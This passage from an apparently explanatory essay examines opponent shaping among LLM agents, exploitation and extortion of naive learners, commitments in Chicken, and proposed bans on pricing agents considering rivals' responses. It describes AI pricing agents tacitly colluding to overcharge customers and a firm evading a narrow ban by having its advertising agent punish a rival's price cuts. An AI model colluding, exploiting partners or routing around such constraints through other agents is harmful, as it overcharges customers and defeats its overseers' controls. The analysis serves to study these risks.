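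Naive agents have fared worse against later learning-aware agents. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained pairs of small language models on four repeated games. In some pairs, one model was a *shaper*, which learned from how its opponent changed over several rounds of training.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Naive learner facing it |
|---|---|---|---|
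| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the stag hunt, both players do best by hunting a stag together, but each can safely catch a hare alone. Naive learners usually hunted hares. The shaper led its partner to hunt the stag with it, which left both better off.

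In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that ignored all responses would always defect and earn at least 1 whatever the other player did. The naive learner fell to 0.10 because it responds to rewards and punishments within a game and ignores only how its own behaviour affects the other agent's learning. The shaper could therefore teach it to cooperate and then take advantage of it. An agent that partly complies with a ban on considering responses can end up worse off than one that fully complies.

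Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with a computer-discovered learning rule in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*. The agent using the rule saw only its own payoffs and the moves in each game. By the end, a naive opponent was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds while the agent cooperated in 16.4%. The agent almost always cooperated with a copy of itself.

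Agents may also learn to use others' responses without a training method designed for it. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) used ordinary reinforcement learning but had each agent play half its games against a wide range of fixed strategies. The agents learned to identify what kind of partner they faced and adapt to it. This made them open to extortion, and when two such agents tried to extort each other, both learned to cooperate. Without the varied partners, they ended up defecting against each other. A developer who wanted agents to ignore responses would therefore have to consider the agents' training partners as well as their learning method.

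Whether this cooperation is good depends on whether it harms others. The two-price market of firms A and B is also a prisoner's dilemma, in which "cooperating" means charging 5.50, so the ability that lets two agents share coins sensibly also lets two sellers overcharge their customers.

### Where ignoring responses costs little

In a very large market, an agent loses almost nothing by ignoring others' responses. Turner's seller, one of a hundred, misjudged its gain by about 1%, and by the same arithmetic a seller among a thousand would misjudge it by about 0.1%.

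In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, and each player has an equilibrium strategy that is safe against any reply. In matching pennies, for example, each player shows heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. A player who chooses heads or tails with equal probability breaks even on average against any opponent. A player who considers the opponent's responses can't do better than this against a good opponent, but may be able to exploit a weak one.

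However, the agent has to play the equilibrium strategy, and it may not find that strategy by learning to play well against the opponent's latest moves. Naive learners in Foerster and colleagues' experiments tended to make predictable choices, and their results varied widely. Garcia Segura and colleagues' naive learner lost nearly every round to the shaper. A designer who wants an agent to ignore responses in a zero-sum game should therefore give it the equilibrium strategy directly, or a learning method that reliably finds it.

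Some auctions make even forecasts unnecessary. In a *second-price auction*, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a painting is worth 100 to A:

- If the highest rival bid is 80, A gains 20 by bidding 100. Bidding 70 would lose the painting.
- If the highest rival bid is 120, A gains nothing by bidding 100. Bidding 130 would win the painting at a loss of 20.

Bidding 100 is best in both cases, and the same reasoning works for any rival bid. A could obey all four bans and still make the best bid. If the winner had to pay its own bid, A would want to bid just over 80 and would need to guess what others planned to bid.

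This holds for a single auction. Over many auctions, the same bidders might take turns winning at low prices. An agent that ignored the others' responses would then give up its share of the savings, which would benefit the seller.

### Changing the rules instead

The second-price auction suggests that instead of constraining the agent, we could change its surroundings so that it has less reason to consider others' responses. For example, a driver turning across oncoming traffic without a light has to judge whether other drivers will let them through, but with a green arrow they mostly need to check that the others have stopped. Making all firms set their prices at the same moment each day also partly reduces their need to consider responses.

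Changing the rules, unlike a ban, doesn't require anyone to inspect an agent's reasoning. The rules also apply to everyone at once, so an agent that complies is at no disadvantage to one that doesn't. But somebody has to control the surroundings. A city can install a traffic light at an intersection, but nobody can direct every pair of people in a cafeteria that way. The designer also has to anticipate how everyone will respond to the new rules, and so takes over some of the strategic reasoning from the agents.

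### Commitments and threats

Opponents may treat an agent differently once they know it ignores responses. The effect can help or hurt the agent, as the game of Chicken shows. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Lee and colleagues use these payoffs:

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A goes straight | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

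Suppose B locks its steering wheel where A can see it. A's best choice is now to swerve and get a payoff of 1. An ordinary strategic driver in A's place would also swerve if the two were never to meet again, but might refuse if they will meet often. Suppose one crash would persuade B to swerve from then on, and A would then swerve too. By refusing, A loses 1 once and gains 2 in every later round, which is worthwhile if A's discount factor is at least one third.

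The possibility that A won't give way can deter B from locking its wheel. B gets 4 from locking it if A gives way and nothing if A doesn't, while B could get 3 if both swerved. So B should lock its wheel only if it thinks A will give way more than three quarters of the time. An agent that ignores responses gives way every time, because it sees no benefit in refusing now to discourage B later. Once B knows this, it can safely lock its wheel first in every round.

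Now suppose A moves first and B only threatens to go straight if A does. A driver who believes the threat expects 0 from going straight and at least 1 from swerving, and so swerves. An agent that ignores responses relies on its forecast of what B usually does, and goes straight if it thinks B is more likely than not to swerve. B then gets 1 if it swerves and 0 if it crashes, so it will probably swerve, leaving A with 4. If B expects this, it has no reason to make the threat.

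B can therefore easily exploit A through commitments it has already made, but can't easily sway A with threats it would still have to carry out. This is dangerous when B can make its threat automatic, for example with a program that always retaliates, because A goes straight anyway and both get 0. Useful threats, such as the threat of a fine, also fail to deter A.

The experiments fit the first half of this account better than the second. In Garcia Segura and colleagues' Chicken games, two naive learners each averaged 2.00 because either one might give way. Against a shaper, the naive learner always gave way. But giving way can be sensible when opponents keep going straight. In Lee and colleagues' tournament, several learning-aware agents did so and often crashed into one another. The naive learner came second of seven, presumably because it swerved. Neither experiment tested an agent that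 ignored an explicit threat.

### A ban on pricing agents only

A ban limited to pricing would avoid most of these losses. A retailer's delivery robots could still expect people to step aside, and its software could still negotiate with suppliers and warn customers about faulty products. If Harrington is right that a pricing program's useful abilities don't depend on influencing rivals, the firm would lose little besides its ability to keep prices high.

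The ban could still do more harm than that in practice. Under a fixed-forecast ban, A may order the wrong amount of stock. Enforcement can do damage too, as when GPT-5-mini set prices near cost or when MONA rules out good strategies. We don't yet know whether a language model trained to follow such a ban would ignore responses only in pricing or elsewhere too.

A narrow ban can also be evaded. Suppose A's pricing agent takes B's price as given, but A's advertising agent starts an expensive campaign in B's best towns whenever B cuts its price. B will soon learn to keep its price high. To prevent this, the ban would have to cover advertising as well, and perhaps product launches and supply contracts, which would further limit what A's agents can do.

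A firm's reasons to adopt the ban voluntarily depend on its position. Suppose only A adopts a fixed-forecast ban, and B knows it. If B also takes A's price as given, both charge 4 and A earns 18 a period. If B instead leads by charging 4.21, A follows at 4.05 and earns 18.65. Being predictable hurts A much less here than in Chicken, because a rival that wants to influence A's price has reason to raise its own.

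Suppose A is outside the market and would pay fixed costs of 12 a period if it entered. B threatens to respond to entry by selling at cost, at a price of 1.

| A's position | A earns without the ban | A earns after adopting it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms are holding 5.50 | 20.25 | 18 to 18.65, after a brief gain from undercutting |
| Both firms are competing at 4 | 18 | 18 to 18.65 |
| B's threat is keeping A out | 0 | About 6 if B backs down, or a loss of about 1.90 if it doesn't |

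The firms the ban is meant for would give up the most by adopting it. A firm that already competes would give up little or nothing, but its customers would gain nothing. An entrant that ignores B's threat to sell at cost might benefit, since B would earn nothing by carrying out the threat and 18 by competing normally. But B may carry it out anyway if it has other entrants to deter.

A firm holding its price at 5.50 would need some outside reason to adopt the ban, such as a legal requirement or a serious risk of damages. In principle, its customers could pay it to do so. Firm A would lose at most 2.25 a period, while its current customers would save 6.75 if the price fell to 4, so they could cover A's loss and still save money. A large corporate buyer might manage such a deal, but ordinary shoppers rarely could, and either would need a way to check that A was keeping its promise.
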